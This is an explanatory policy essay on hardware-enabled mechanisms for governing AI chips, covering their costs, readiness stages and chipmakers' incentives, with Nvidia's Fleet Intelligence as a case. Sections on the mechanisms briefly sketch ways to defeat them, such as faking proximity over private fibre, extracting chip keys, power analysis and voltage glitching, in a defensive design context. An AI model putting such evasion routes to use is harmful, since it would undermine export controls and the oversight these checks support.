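# Who pays to prepare AI chip governance before the law requires it

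## What is being prepared, in what stages and at what cost

An AI chip, or AI accelerator, is a processor specialised for the matrix arithmetic behind modern AI models. Most AI chips are graphics processing units (GPUs) or close relatives, and a leading developer may train a single model on more than 100,000 at once. A hardware-enabled mechanism (HEM) is a feature of such a chip, or of the firmware or software that runs on it, that helps somebody verify or limit the chip's use. A governed chip is one that ships with at least one HEM working. Governments care about HEMs mainly because they want to know whether exported chips stay where the buyer said they would, and because they may one day want to check that a company or a rival state is keeping a promise about how it trains AI. A mandate is a binding requirement that AI chips carry an HEM, and Congress had passed none by 6 December 2026.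 In mid-November the nearest candidate, the Chip Security Act, was still only under consideration for the annual defence bill, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026).

Very few companies could build a governed chip. Nvidia leads the design of AI chips, TSMC of Taiwan fabricates them, and ASML and a few others make the machines that TSMC needs. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) reports that high-end data-centre AI chips made up less than 0.00025% of all chips produced as of 2023, or fewer than one in 400,000. Rules for them would therefore leave almost all of the chip industry unaffected. But because so few companies can build governed chips, a handful of firms can delay the whole effort. Design is slowly spreading, with Amazon,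 Microsoft, Meta and OpenAI all running their own chip projects, so a mechanism that fits only Nvidia's products would miss a growing share of the market.

### Four mechanisms and one combined design

Location verification uses the speed of light to limit how far a chip can be from a server at a known place, called a "landmark". The server sends the chip a challenge over the internet, the chip signs its reply with a private key that no other chip holds, and the server times the exchange. If the reply takes *t* seconds, the chip can be no further away than *ct*/2, where *c* is the speed of light, so a reply within 10 milliseconds puts it inside a circle of radius 1,500 km around the landmark. Several landmarks together narrow the area. Delaying the reply only widens the circle, and a regulator can treat a chip as being in a forbidden country if its circle includes one. Speeding the reply up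 is harder but possible. Regulators who want a finer estimate calibrate delay against ordinary internet routes, and a private fibre line faster than those routes makes the chip look closer than it is. It is easier to cheat if the owner can extract the private key and load it onto another device where the chip ought to be.

Offline licensing makes a chip's operation depend on a licence, a small signed file that allows a set amount of computation. A meter on the chip counts the computation, and when the allowance runs out, the chip slows down or stops until the owner loads a new licence. The licence can arrive by any channel, so the chip needs no internet connection. O'Gara and colleagues describe defences against the obvious ways to cheat. The chip detects forged licences by checking the issuer's signature against a public key in memory that nobody can rewrite. To prevent reuse, licences can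 carry rising serial numbers, with the chip rejecting any number it has already passed. Each licence also names a single device, so one licence can't serve a whole warehouse. Intel already sells a similar product, Intel On Demand, which unlocks processor features for customers who pay.

Workload attestation is a signed report on what the chip has been doing. The measuring and signing happen inside a trusted execution environment, a part of the processor whose contents the machine's owner cannot read or alter. The report might state only how much computation a training run used, or it might also confirm that the developer ran a particular safety test or left out a particular dataset, without revealing the model. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) notes that the version on Nvidia's GPUs did not yet support workloads that span several GPUs, while frontier training runs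 span hundreds or thousands.

All of these schemes assume that the owner does not open the box, so people also work on tamper-protected enclosures. A tamper-evident enclosure leaves marks that an inspector can find later. A tamper-responsive one wipes the chip's secret keys or destroys the chip when its sensors detect a break-in. One such sensor is a fine conductive mesh in the walls whose electrical properties change when somebody drills through it. Banks and governments have used small devices of this kind for decades, but AI chips are much harder to enclose because of their heat. Nvidia's B200 gives off up to 1,200 watts, which has to escape through the same wall that keeps attackers out. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) found only four products with the top rating for physical protection under the American FIPS 140 standard, all from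 IBM or a firm named Private Machines, and little public information on how they work.

The most ambitious proposal combines these pieces in a flexible hardware-enabled guarantee, or FlexHEG. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025), a study commissioned by the British research funder ARIA, puts each AI chip in a tamper-proof enclosure with a second, simpler "guarantee processor". This processor monitors the data and instructions that pass between the chip and the outside world. It can sign claims about them, such as that a model took less than a certain amount of computation to train, without revealing anything else. It can also enforce rules, and the rules can change through updates that a chosen group, from the chip's owner up to a quorum of states, has to sign. The design is open source so that governments that distrust each other can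 inspect it.

### From paper to data centre

Engineers often rate a technology's maturity by its technology readiness level (TRL), which runs from 1, where someone has observed the basic principle, to 9, where the technology has been shown to work in operation. For chip governance, it helps to divide the same progression into five stages, because different people have to pay for and agree to each.

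| Stage | What comes out of it | TRL (approximate) | Who has to cooperate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Design study | An architecture, a list of attacks to withstand, a specification | 1–3 | Only the researchers |
| Prototype | A working model on a test board or an existing chip | 4–5 | Often the chipmaker, for documentation and signed firmware |
| Adversarial testing | A record of what attackers broke and how much effort it took | 6 | Independent laboratories, and the chipmaker for samples and design details |
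| Chip integration | A production chip that contains the feature | 7–8 | The chipmaker and its fabricator |
| Deployment | Governed chips at work, with the servers or inspectors they need | 9 | The chipmaker, data-centre operators and usually a regulator |

Readiness levels are a loose fit for chip governance, especially for adversarial testing. They measure whether a technology works in its intended surroundings, which for most technologies do not include an owner with a laboratory trying to defeat it. The secure boot and remote attestation in Nvidia's H100, a mass-market product, appear to belong at level 9, but Nvidia designed them for cloud customers who share machines. According to a RAND report quoted by Ansari, they do not protect the GPU's operation against physical attack. As tools for policing the chip's own owner, they have not yet passed the adversarial testing stage in the middle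 of the table.

A design study is cheap. Petrie and Aarne estimate that it would take 2 to 4 person-years to study thoroughly whether existing network cards and security processors could serve as the guarantee processor. A university or non-profit can do much of this work from public documents.

Prototypes cost more. Petrie and Aarne estimate that adapting tamper-evident seals and housings to data-centre hardware would take 2 to 10 person-years, and designing an open-source guarantee processor 10 to 40. They estimate about 24 person-years for a language that describes AI workloads and tools that translate chip instructions into it, 4 for basic compliance checks, and a further 10 or more for more sophisticated ones. With the design study, the total is roughly 40 to 90 person-years. They budget $10 million to $100 million for the whole programme, run by a third party rather than the chip companies.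 If a person-year costs $250,000, which is an assumption and perhaps low for chip designers, labour accounts for roughly $10 million to $23 million. The upper part of the budget range presumably covers what the person-years leave out, such as test chips, outsiders to attack the designs, integration work and failed approaches.

The chipmaker starts to matter at this point because its chips run only firmware that carries its signature, so an outsider who wants to repurpose a processor on an Nvidia board cannot simply load new code. O'Gara and colleagues suggest that researchers without a partner use FPGAs, chips whose circuits the user can reconfigure, and Petrie and Aarne propose programmable network cards for the same reason. One existing FlexHEG prototype avoids the problem by measuring the accelerator's power consumption from outside. Such workarounds can show that the logic is sound, but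 they provide much less evidence about whether it would work in a chip running at full speed and heat.

Adversarial testing has the least cost data of any stage. Petrie and Aarne call for external "red teams", who try to break the mechanism, in several parts of their roadmap but give them no separate budget. The price must depend heavily on which attackers the mechanism has to stop. *Secure, Governable Chips* (2024), from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, distinguishes minimally, covertly and openly adversarial settings. In a minimally adversarial setting, the owner will not spend much on cheating and fears being caught. In an openly adversarial one, the owner will spend heavily and does not mind who knows. Ansari similarly divides attackers by type. A company dodging a reporting rule will mostly look for software flaws. A well-funded group can read secrets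 from a chip's power draw, or drop the voltage just as the chip checks a signature so that the check wrongly passes. A state can edit circuits with an ion beam, although it cannot do that economically to thousands of chips, and the bigger worry is that it plants a flaw at the factory. Ansari concludes that the sensible target is the one nuclear inspectors use, where tampering is possible but leaves evidence. Testing to that standard would cost far less than trying to find a chip nobody can break.

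Petrie and colleagues point out that no standard exists for tamper protection suitable for AI chips, so laboratories have no agreed criteria to test against. To get testing started, CNAS proposes a public prize for anyone who finds flaws in the hardware security of chips already on sale.

Integrating the feature into chips is the chipmaker's job. Petrie and Aarne roughly estimate that getting a change into all the leading designs takes 1 to 4 years, and they mention reports that a major architectural change at Nvidia takes three years from design to rollout. CNAS estimates 18 months to 4 years of work by the leading firms, mostly on security against tampering. Both estimates are in time, not dollars. The $10 million to $100 million above doesn't indicate what integration would cost, because it covers outsiders' work and excludes the chipmaker's engineers and production runs. O'Gara and colleagues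 assume a new generation of AI chips about every two years, so a feature that misses the cut-off for one design probably has to wait two years for the next.

The added silicon, by contrast, looks cheap. One design for built-in off-switches that Ansari reviews would scatter 10,000 small security blocks across a chip, each with up to 40,000 transistors. The total would be at most 400 million transistors, or 0.5% of the 80 billion on an H100. Based on experience with smartcards and payment terminals, Ansari suspects the blocks would need more transistors to defend against power analysis and voltage tampering. Even if they had to be three times larger, they would take up only 1.5% of the chip. A chipmaker would mainly be giving up scarce engineering time on its most valuable product.

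Deployment adds more years because older chips remain in use after new ones launch. Using data from the research institute Epoch AI, Petrie and Aarne estimate that it takes 2.7 to 3.9 years from the launch of a new generation until the previous one stops being useful for frontier development. Added to the 1 to 4 years for integration, this gives 3.7 to 7.9 years from when the manufacturer starts work until governed chips have displaced ungoverned ones at the frontier. Ansari adds four years for wide deployment to the CNAS development estimate and gets 6 to 8 years or more for the most demanding mechanisms. The two calculations are not fully independent, because Aarne contributed to both underlying estimates.

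### Software, retrofit or silicon

How much of this process a mechanism has to go through depends on where in the machine it is built. Software and firmware updates are by far the cheapest route, and they can reach chips already in use. For location verification, Ansari cites an estimate by the researchers Brass and Aarne of less than $1 million over several years to set up and maintain the scheme, with several dozen landmark servers. CSET's *Tracking AI Chips*, a September 2026 assessment from a Georgetown University research centre, is more cautious, describing the cost as "feasible but non-trivial". The two may differ partly because CSET's preferred system also includes physical inspectors to follow up suspicious readings and a certified third party to run the servers. Sending inspectors to data centres abroad could easily cost more than the servers.

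This route's weakness is that it relies on the chip's existing security. Software can attest to what ran on a machine, but the owner can leave it out. Firmware is harder to avoid because the chip checks its signature, though the voltage trick works on chips that lack protection from it. Outside developers need little money to take this route, but they need the manufacturer to agree to sign their firmware.

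Retrofitting means adding parts to a machine after it has left the factory, such as an enclosure around a server or a replacement network card that acts as the guarantee processor. Most of the $10 million to $100 million would go to retrofitting. Petrie and Aarne think a basic tamper-evident enclosure could be ready in 1 to 3 years, and a fuller FlexHEG system in 2 to 4 years, by retrofit or firmware, if integration turns out to be easy. They call the difficulty of integration the main uncertainty of the whole project. Large cloud companies already have their own network hardware and security protocols, and replacing them would probably be possible but costly.

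The size of an enclosure also involves a tradeoff. One that wraps a whole rack is quicker to design than one that fits a particular chip. But the more chips it holds, the more often one of them fails and somebody has to open it, and an attacker who gets through it reaches all of them. Some designs include spare chips to avoid repairs, which adds to the cost.

Changes to the silicon offer the best security. A guarantee processor on the main die monitors signals that never leave the chip, and an attacker would need very specialised equipment to interfere with them. But changing the silicon is also the slowest route, depends entirely on the manufacturer, and cannot protect chips already sold. For this reason, O'Gara and colleagues regard approaches that need significant redesign as less promising and favour retrofits where possible.

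Petrie and Aarne also roughly guess that buyers of AI hardware would accept extra costs of 1 to 2% in ordinary circumstances, 5% if a regulation requires it, and 20% if there is high-level support. On those numbers, a mechanism that adds 4% to the price of a data centre would be too expensive in ordinary circumstances but acceptable if a regulation required it.

### What could be used now

Ansari's 2026 taxonomy tries to sort these mechanisms by technology readiness level (TRL), whereas policy papers tend to discuss them as if they were all equally developed. It covers 20 mechanisms, some of which appear at more than one level because they have an easy and a hard version. There are four tiers: currently deployable (TRL 7–9), near-term (TRL 4–6, needing engineering but no fundamental research), requires R&D (TRL 2–3, plausible but without a working prototype) and speculative (TRL 1).

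The top tier, which is ready today, contains cloud providers' billing records, software that recognises AI training from its pattern of activity, electricity monitoring, customs data, physical inspections, suspension of cloud accounts, export controls, and licensing rules that rely on reports. These measures are mostly administrative, and almost none requires new chip features. The near-term tier contains the first true HEMs, which are software location checks and simple forms of remote attestation that build on existing commercial features. On-chip metering of computation, attestation that would withstand a determined adversary, FlexHEG, off-switches and hardware-enforced licensing all still require R&D. The bottom tier contains schemes in which several governments must jointly approve a training run, and limits built into the chip on how many other chips it can connect to.

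Ansari rated the mechanisms from published literature and took the more conservative view where sources disagreed, so the ratings can understate what companies have working in private. Some are also lower than advocates' ratings. CNAS's *Technology to Secure the AI Chip Supply Chain* (2024) listed country-level location verification among mechanisms that were "implementable immediately", whereas Ansari rates the software version as near-term and a strongly tamper-resistant hardware version as in R&D. Both can be right, because checking a chip's location by ping is easy when its owner cooperates and difficult when the owner is a smuggler. CSET's view falls between the two. It says location checks would generate leads and raise smugglers' costs, but it thinks their significant shortcomings have had too little attention.

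In the taxonomy, the tools best suited to a treaty between rivals are the least mature, apart from physical inspection and some monitoring of the supply chain. Such a treaty needs metering, proof of training and tamper-resistant enforcement, while a domestic regulator can manage with cloud records and identity checks, which are more mature.

### The lead-time argument

O'Gara and colleagues conclude from this that research "cannot be purely reactive". Nobody knows which rules governments will want for AI in five years, or whether they will want any. Changes to hardware, and to the software around it, take a long time to reach commercial production. If research starts only after a government has chosen a policy, the government will have no means of carrying it out. They want engineers to build a set of tools that developers and governments can later choose whether to use, and they prefer flexible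 tools because the eventual use is unknown.

*Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman 2026) quotes the version of the bill that a House committee passed in March 2026, which gives the Commerce Department up to a year to impose a requirement and limits that requirement to techniques "feasible and appropriate" on the date of enactment. A law in that form can make companies adopt techniques that already exist, but it cannot make them use an enclosure that is still unfinished. One year is also shorter than nearly every time estimate above for anything beyond software.

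Delay also lets ungoverned chips accumulate. Epoch AI has estimated that the total computing power of Nvidia chips doubles every ten months, and at that rate a year's delay multiplies the ungoverned stock by about 2.3. If every new chip were then governed, the same growth would reduce the old stock to an eighth of total computing power after thirty months. The accumulation therefore matters less to a regulator concerned with the frontier, where old chips soon become irrelevant, than to one concerned with smugglers or rogue groups. Such groups need only a certain amount of computing power to build something dangerous, and that amount shrinks as algorithms improve.

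There are good reasons to discount the argument somewhat. Software location checks take little time to prepare, so a government that wanted them could probably wait until it had decided to require them. Early work can also be wasted. O'Gara and colleagues themselves warn against fitting mechanisms too closely to today's chips, because chip designs and training methods keep changing. A more serious objection is that it may already be too late for the slowest route, which requires changes to the silicon. On Petrie and Aarne's figures, if a chipmaker began that work at the end of 2026, its governed chips would displace ungoverned ones at the frontier between mid-2030 and late 2034. Ansari thinks that in a pessimistic case the concentration of chip manufacturing, without which a mandate could not be enforced, could erode by about 2032.

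Petrie and colleagues expect critics to say that their proposal is excessive and that it would take too long, and they concede that one of these criticisms may prove right. They answer that partial results would still be useful. Even a small batch of trustworthy chips would let two states jointly test a model, and better physical security helps AI companies protect their models from theft. This is a fair defence of enclosures and guarantee processors, which somebody might want to buy anyway. The argument is weaker for offline licensing, which offers a chip's owner very little except some protection if the chip is stolen.

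## Why a chipmaker would underinvest: the public-good argument

A chipmaker that starts on governance features before a mandate exists pays now and gains later, if it gains at all. The argument that it will do too little of this work goes like this:

1. Preparing a feature costs money, and the firm has to spend most of it before anybody knows whether a mandate will come.
2. Much of what the money buys is knowledge, which rivals can use once it is public.
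3. Most of the benefit of being ready goes to people who aren't buying chips, namely governments that want to enforce export controls or check a treaty, and the public they protect.
4. The firm compares the cost with its own gain and ignores everybody else's.
5. So some work that would benefit society as a whole loses money for every firm that could do it, and nobody does it.

Economists have long made this point about knowledge. In 1954, Paul Samuelson described public goods as goods that one person can use without leaving less for anybody else. Private buyers pay for too little of them because each counts only their own benefit. Richard Nelson in 1959 and Kenneth Arrow in 1962 applied similar reasoning to research. A discovery is expensive to make and cheap to copy, so the firm that makes it collects only part of its value, and the rest "spills over" to others. In 2013, Nicholas Bloom,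 Mark Schankerman and John Van Reenen estimated that research by American firms returned at least twice as much to society as to the firm that paid for it.

### Which parts are public goods

Only the open knowledge that goes into chip governance is a true public good. A governed chip is an ordinary product that one customer buys and others then can't have, except that people other than the customer also benefit from it.

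| Output | Can many use it at once? | Can the maker exclude non-payers? | What it is |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published design, list of attacks or test result | Yes | No, once it is public | Public good |
| Open technical standard | Yes | No | Public good |
| Network of landmark servers for location checks | Yes, up to its capacity | Yes | Club good (shared, but the operator can charge for entry) |
| Engineers' experience of building the feature | Partly | Mostly, until the engineers change jobs | Private knowledge that leaks |
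| Governed chip | No | Yes | Private product with external benefits |

The public goods are probably the cheaper part of the research and development. CNAS expects the firms that build and sell AI chips to do the large majority of the work, leaving to outsiders mainly the parts that would benefit from being standardized across the industry, such as tamper-proof enclosures.

The two problems have different remedies. A funder can pay for a test result and publish it. For a governed chip, someone has to cover the difference between the price and what the customer is willing to pay, or require the customer to pay the full price.

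Firms can sometimes use patents or secrecy to keep knowledge from leaking, but neither helps much here. A patent on a feature is worth only what customers will pay for it, and few customers ask for a chip that reports how they use it. Secrecy would not work for a design like FlexHEG, because rival governments would trust it only if they could inspect it.

### A worked example

All the figures in this example are invented. There is a 30% chance of a mandate. By spending $100 million now, a chipmaker could have a feature ready 24 months sooner than if it waited. If the mandate comes, each month of earlier readiness is worth $50 million to society as a whole. The expected social gain is

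0.3 × 24 × $50 million = $360 million,

which is $260 million more than the cost. But a firm that captures a tenth of the gain expects only $36 million. It would lose $64 million on the project, so it does not invest.

If the mandate were certain, the work would be worth $1.2 billion to society and $120 million to the firm. Society therefore breaks even when the chance of a mandate is about 8%, and the firm breaks even at about 83%. Between those two probabilities, the work is worth doing for society, but the firm won't do it. The firm starts only when the law is nearly certain, and by then it has lost most of the head start.

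Something like this may be happening with location verification. On 3 December 2026, Tim Scott, chair of the Senate Banking Committee, signalled support for a set of bills restricting chip sales to China, which committee members want in the annual defence bill (Political Wire, *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill*, 2026). Three days earlier, Nvidia had announced that foreign companies renting out its chips must use its location tool, Fleet Intelligence (Stanciuc, *Nvidia export compliance push aims to ‘protect American technology’*, 2026). Nvidia had other reasons to act that week, including reports that its most advanced chips had reached China.

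The most important number in the example is the tenth of the social gain that the firm captures. It would break even at 28%. Bloom and his co-authors estimate that a typical firm's return is at most half of society's, and a chipmaker that captured half would receive $180 million and build the feature without any help. This comparison is loose, because a rate of return is not quite the same as a share of a one-off gain. Still, it suggests that the argument works only if considerably more of the benefit goes to others than with ordinary research. That is plausible, because ordinary research spillovers go mostly to other firms and their customers, while the benefits of chip governance go mostly to governments and the public.

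### Three more reasons to hold back

So far the firm's gain has been small but positive. It could easily be negative.

Proving that a feature works may make a mandate more likely. Continuing with invented figures, suppose a mandate would cost the firm $300 million in compliance and lost sales, and a working prototype raises the chance of one from 30% to 40%. The firm's expected gain from being ready rises to $48 million, but the higher chance of a mandate adds $30 million in expected losses, so its shortfall grows from $64 million to $82 million. If the mandate is a good one, making it more likely also increases the prototype's value to society.

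The Chip Security Act gives chipmakers a direct reason to underinvest. The March 2026 text that Rehman quotes would require only techniques that are feasible on the day the bill becomes law, so a chipmaker that perfects a technique before then adds to what the government can demand of it.

Firms' public and private statements are at least consistent with this fear. The American chip industry's trade association, whose members include Nvidia, opposed the act in a March 2026 statement that called the mechanisms "new, untested, and potentially infeasible" (SIA 2026). Yet according to Newsroom America, Representative Bill Foster, a cosponsor of the act, says that when he discussed the technical questions with Nvidia's representatives, their reaction was "yeah, of course we can do this", though they never put it in writing.

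This is one legislator's account, and Nvidia did not respond when asked to confirm it. The two statements also don't flatly contradict each other, since the association speaks for many firms and was objecting to a blanket requirement. Still, Nvidia had already called software-based location verification "technically feasible to develop", according to *The Chip Security Act*, a defence of the bill by the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, an advocacy group. The group complains of a "Catch-22" in which trade associations oppose deploying the technology and then cite the lack of deployment as evidence that it won't work.

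Firms may also fear that making the first mandate easy to meet will bring on stricter ones. Export Compliance Daily's *Nvidia Opposes Potential Kill Switch Feature in Exported Chips* (2025) reports that some technology policy experts warned that a location requirement could eventually lead to more intrusive mechanisms. Foster has since given them some grounds for this concern by telling an interviewer that he intends to introduce a stricter bill in the new year, under which an advanced GPU would need a licence to operate.

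Foreign buyers are another worry, because they may not want a chip that reports to the US government, let alone one that the government can switch off. Nvidia's *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware* compares built-in controls to the Clipper chip, an American encryption device from 1993 that gave the government a way to read users' messages. Foreign firms responded to Clipper by promoting the privacy and sovereignty their alternatives offered, according to *The Architecture of AI Leadership*, an analysis of the Chip Security Act by the Washington think tank CSIS.

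The Center for AI Safety Action Fund replies that a location check needs no new hardware and can't read anybody's data. This is right about the technology, but a firm can lose sales even when buyers' fears are mistaken. Mike Flynn of the Information Technology Industry Council, an industry group, calls allies' current concerns about American technology "unfounded" in DQIndia's *The Unintended Consequence of the Chip Security Act*. He still expects Chinese companies to win customers by advertising chips without tracking.

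The best recent evidence for the distrust problem is a dispute over the H20, a chip Nvidia designed for the Chinese market. In July 2025 Chinese regulators summoned Nvidia over alleged backdoors in the chip. According to CSIS, they cited claims from American experts that the chips could be tracked or disabled remotely. But the case also partly undermines the argument. Nvidia strongly denied that the chips had any backdoors, and if that is true, it was distrusted for a feature it hadn't built. China also wants its own companies to buy Chinese chips, which gives its regulators a motive to raise suspicions whatever Nvidia builds. Avoiding governance research may therefore protect a firm's reputation less than the firm hopes.

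Finally, a firm that moves first bears costs that its rivals avoid. For location verification, CSIS estimates that the firmware update would cost under $1 million and a network of 100 to 500 landmark servers $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year. The firm would also have to pay for audits, incident procedures, and coordination between lawyers, engineers and salespeople, all without "clear commercial upside". But the firmware and server costs are small compared with the more than $500 million needed to design a leading AI chip, and CSIS thinks chipmakers worry mainly about strategic risks, not the technical cost.

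This suggests that a shortage of research money explains very little of the delay in location verification, and that fear of mandates and lost customers explains more. Money matters more for enclosures and guarantee processors, which need tens of millions of dollars and a lot of scarce engineering time.

More seriously, a chipmaker that adds the feature first can lose customers who dislike it to a rival that lacks it. A mandate would prevent this among American firms by binding them all at once, but it wouldn't bind Chinese firms.

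CNAS argues that early movers would have a head start in showing that they comply and might get into restricted markets sooner. This is true if a mandate comes, but the head start is worth little otherwise. The Biden administration's AI Diffusion Framework of January 2025 would have required extensive security measures at certain foreign data centres from 2026, but the Trump administration scrapped it in May 2025. A firm that had rushed to prepare for it would have had to find another use for the work.

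### What a chipmaker could gain anyway

For some features, a tenth is probably too low an estimate of what the firm captures.

The strongest private demand is for protecting models and data. AI companies want to stop thieves from copying their models' weights, the numbers that training produces, and cloud customers want to process private data on machines they don't own. Petrie and colleagues attribute the development of confidential computing to this demand. Confidential computing encrypts data inside the processor and lets the chip prove how it is configured. When they wrote in April 2025, Nvidia had suggested that its next generation would extend this to jobs that span several GPUs, and Amazon was working on network cards that would encrypt all traffic between its servers. These firms invested voluntarily, and workload attestation can build on their work.

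However, customers want protection from other people, such as thieves. An AI company that owns its chips has no reason to secure them against itself, whereas a regulator needs a mechanism that holds up against the owner. The private market will therefore probably pay for much of the attestation technology and some physical security, but it is much less likely to pay for the final hardening that makes either useful to a regulator.

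Location tracking has private uses too, as Flynn concedes. Alphabet tracks its in-house Tensor chips across its data centres to guard against theft, according to two sources quoted by Reuters and cited in Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia GPU tracking tech proposed by US lawmakers in smuggling crackdown*. Alphabet designs and keeps these chips, so it gets the whole benefit of knowing where they are. Nvidia sells its chips, so the customer bears the loss if one is later stolen.

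Chipmakers could also use HEMs to enforce their own terms of service. Some customers have bought large numbers of Nvidia's gaming GPUs and connected them to train AI, which breaches Nvidia's terms and can be cheaper than buying data-centre chips. O'Gara and colleagues point out that a chipmaker could keep the gaming and data-centre markets separate if it could detect this. Nvidia did something similar in 2021, when it sold gaming cards that detected cryptocurrency mining and roughly halved its speed, while offering miners a separate product. So a chipmaker will restrict how customers use its chips when doing so is profitable. But the profit here comes from restricting gaming cards, and governments mostly want to govern data-centre chips.

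Access to export markets could be worth far more than any of this. If governments could reliably verify a chip's location, they would have less reason to extend export controls to countries that smugglers use as a route to China. NBC News' *Bill that would mandate AI chip location tracking gains industry support* reports that six companies told congressional leaders, in a letter supporting the Chip Security Act, that verification would increase sales and speed up export approvals.

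A chipmaker gets this benefit only if the government relaxes something in return, and it can't count on that when it decides whether to invest. O'Gara and colleagues think governments might need extremely high confidence before rolling back existing controls. A more realistic hope is that verification would stop the controls from spreading.

Verification could also reduce sales, because a chipmaker earns money on chips that smugglers later divert. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund cites an estimate that smugglers took 140,000 chips, worth $5 billion to $7 billion, into China in 2024. That is about 4 to 5% of Nvidia's revenue of roughly $130 billion in the financial year ending January 2025. Nvidia would not lose all of that revenue when chips are scarce, because it could sell the chips to other buyers. It would lose more when supply was plentiful.

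### Does one dominant firm solve the problem?

Free-riding is usually worst when many firms share a benefit, since each gets only a small share of it and hopes another will pay. Mancur Olson argued in *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965) that a group can still get its public good if one member gains enough to pay for all of it. Nvidia, which leads the market by a wide margin, looks like it could be that member for chipmakers.

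In the worked example, suppose that rivals who copied the feature would gain another $36 million between them. A monopolist would have no rivals and would collect both amounts, or $72 million, which is still $28 million less than the cost. In a more concentrated market, a chipmaker can capture more of the benefits that would otherwise go to competitors, but not those that go to governments and the public, which are $288 million in this example.

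Dominance also helps because buyers who distrust a governed chip can't easily leave if nobody else sells one as good, and because a dominant firm's design is likely to become the standard. But Arrow also argued in his 1962 paper that a monopolist gains less from a new product than a newcomer would, because the new product partly replaces what the monopolist already sells. A governed Nvidia chip would mostly replace sales of Nvidia's ungoverned chips. A smaller rival could use governance features to win over cautious governments, though only if its chips were good enough in other respects.

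Olson's reasoning also applies to lobbying. A few large firms can easily organise against a mandate, while the people who would benefit from one are numerous and mostly unaware of it. So concentration might help the industry resist a mandate more than it helps the industry prepare for one.

Large buyers that also design chips may have a stronger incentive than Nvidia to invest. AMD, Google, Microsoft and Nvidia jointly started Caliptra, an open-source security block that Petrie and colleagues suggest as a possible basis for the guarantee processor. Google and Microsoft buy chips from several suppliers, so they gain directly from a block they can inspect and that works the same way in every chip. Caliptra shows that chip companies sometimes pay for public goods together, at least when the good also protects their own data centres.

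### Maybe the features are not worth having

A sceptic can accept the economics and still think that chipmakers are right not to invest. Almost any unfunded project looks like a market failure if its supporters can assert a large enough public benefit. The conclusion of the worked example depends on the figure of $50 million a month, which nobody has measured. If it were really $10 million, the expected social gain would be $72 million and the project would waste money. The project breaks even for society at about $14 million a month.

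CSIS describes critics who give reasons to think the true figure for location verification is low. A chip in Singapore might be serving an American university or a Chinese military contractor, and nobody can tell which from its location. Big cloud companies rarely run all their chips at once, so a chip that goes silent isn't necessarily smuggled. Software that "calls home" also gives attackers another way in. And a Chinese company that can rent computing power from an American cloud doesn't need to smuggle chips. CSIS would rather spend the money on investigators at the Commerce Department's export-control bureau.

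These objections are serious, but they concern particular mechanisms and can't be inferred from chipmakers not paying. If a chipmaker won't spend $100 million on a feature, we learn that it expects to gain less than that, but almost nothing about what the feature is worth to anyone else. We would learn more if governments, which stand to gain the most, looked closely at a feature and declined to fund it.

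The other reply is that preparation creates an option, the ability to use a feature later without having to. O'Gara and colleagues present their research programme this way, and CNAS notes that governments need not use security features as soon as chips carry them. An option can be worth paying for even if you will probably never use it.

A variation on the invented example shows why. Suppose there is only a one-in-four chance that the feature is worth $50 million a month, and that otherwise it is worth nothing. Committing the whole $100 million at once brings an expected gain of a quarter of $360 million, or $90 million, so it loses $10 million. Now suppose that the first $20 million pays for a design study, a prototype and an attack by an independent laboratory, and that these reveal whether the feature is any good. The funder spends the other $80 million only if it is. The expected result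 is

−$20 million + 0.25 × ($360 million − $80 million) = +$50 million.

The improvement comes entirely from being able to stop, since the feature is no more likely to work than before. The early stages can therefore be worth funding even for somebody who expects the feature to fail. For the same reason, an honest report of a failed prototype is worth paying for. The calculation no longer holds if the funder can't bring itself to stop, which is common in research programmes with enthusiastic supporters.

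Option theory also explains why the chipmaker waits. Avinash Dixit and Robert Pindyck argued in *Investment under Uncertainty* (1994) that a firm that can't recover its investment and expects to know more later should often wait, even if the project looks mildly profitable today. A chipmaker loses little by waiting, since the March text of the Chip Security Act would require only what is already feasible. Other people bear most of the cost of the delay, which is $50 million a month in the example.

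The option-value reply overlooks that a government would hold the option, while the chips' owners would live with the consequences. An option can't hurt its holder, who can always decline to use it, but this one could hurt the owners. Anybody who expects governments to abuse such powers will see the tools' very existence as a drawback. Petrie and colleagues accept that a comprehensive global regime for controlling computing power would have significant potential for abuse, but they argue that mechanisms which only verify claims would give states no coercive power that they don't already have. That is a reason to fund attestation, which only produces signed reports, before licensing, which can stop a chip from working.

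## What chipmakers and security vendors have paid for themselves

Nvidia has spent more on governance features than the argument so far would predict, since it implies that a chipmaker should spend almost nothing until a mandate is nearly certain. Nvidia built a free tool that can show where its GPUs are, and announced on 30 November 2026, after eighteen months of pressure from Washington, that some customers would have to use it. Before building the tool, it had put security features into its GPUs without being pressured, because cloud customers wanted them.

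### Fleet Intelligence

In December 2025, according to Newsroom America, Nvidia announced Fleet Intelligence, software that lets companies monitor how their GPUs perform across several data centres. Customers install a small program on their servers that collects readings from the GPUs and sends them to a service Nvidia manages. *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* (Martin, 2026) lists the uses Nvidia advertised in May 2026: viewing all of a customer's GPUs together, monitoring their health, and checking their integrity cryptographically.

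The integrity check matters most for governance. Each of Nvidia's recent data-centre GPUs leaves the factory with a private key, which it uses to sign a statement of its identity and current firmware. A server checks the signature and compares the firmware with a list of approved versions. A customer therefore can't pass off one GPU as another by copying its serial number. The location reading is rougher. Reuters reported in December 2025 that the software times signals between the GPU and Nvidia's servers, which serve as the landmarks in the landmark method. Nvidia confirmed to Reuters that the tool could indicate which country a chip was in, but would not elaborate on whether it could prevent smuggling.

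Nvidia says Fleet Intelligence covers more than 100,000 data-centre GPUs. The estimate of 140,000 smuggled chips implies a price of $36,000 to $50,000 each. At that price, 100,000 GPUs would be worth $3.6 billion to $5 billion, or roughly 3 to 4% of Nvidia's revenue in the financial year ending January 2025. Nvidia has sold many more chips since then, so the tool must cover a smaller share of the Nvidia chips now in use.

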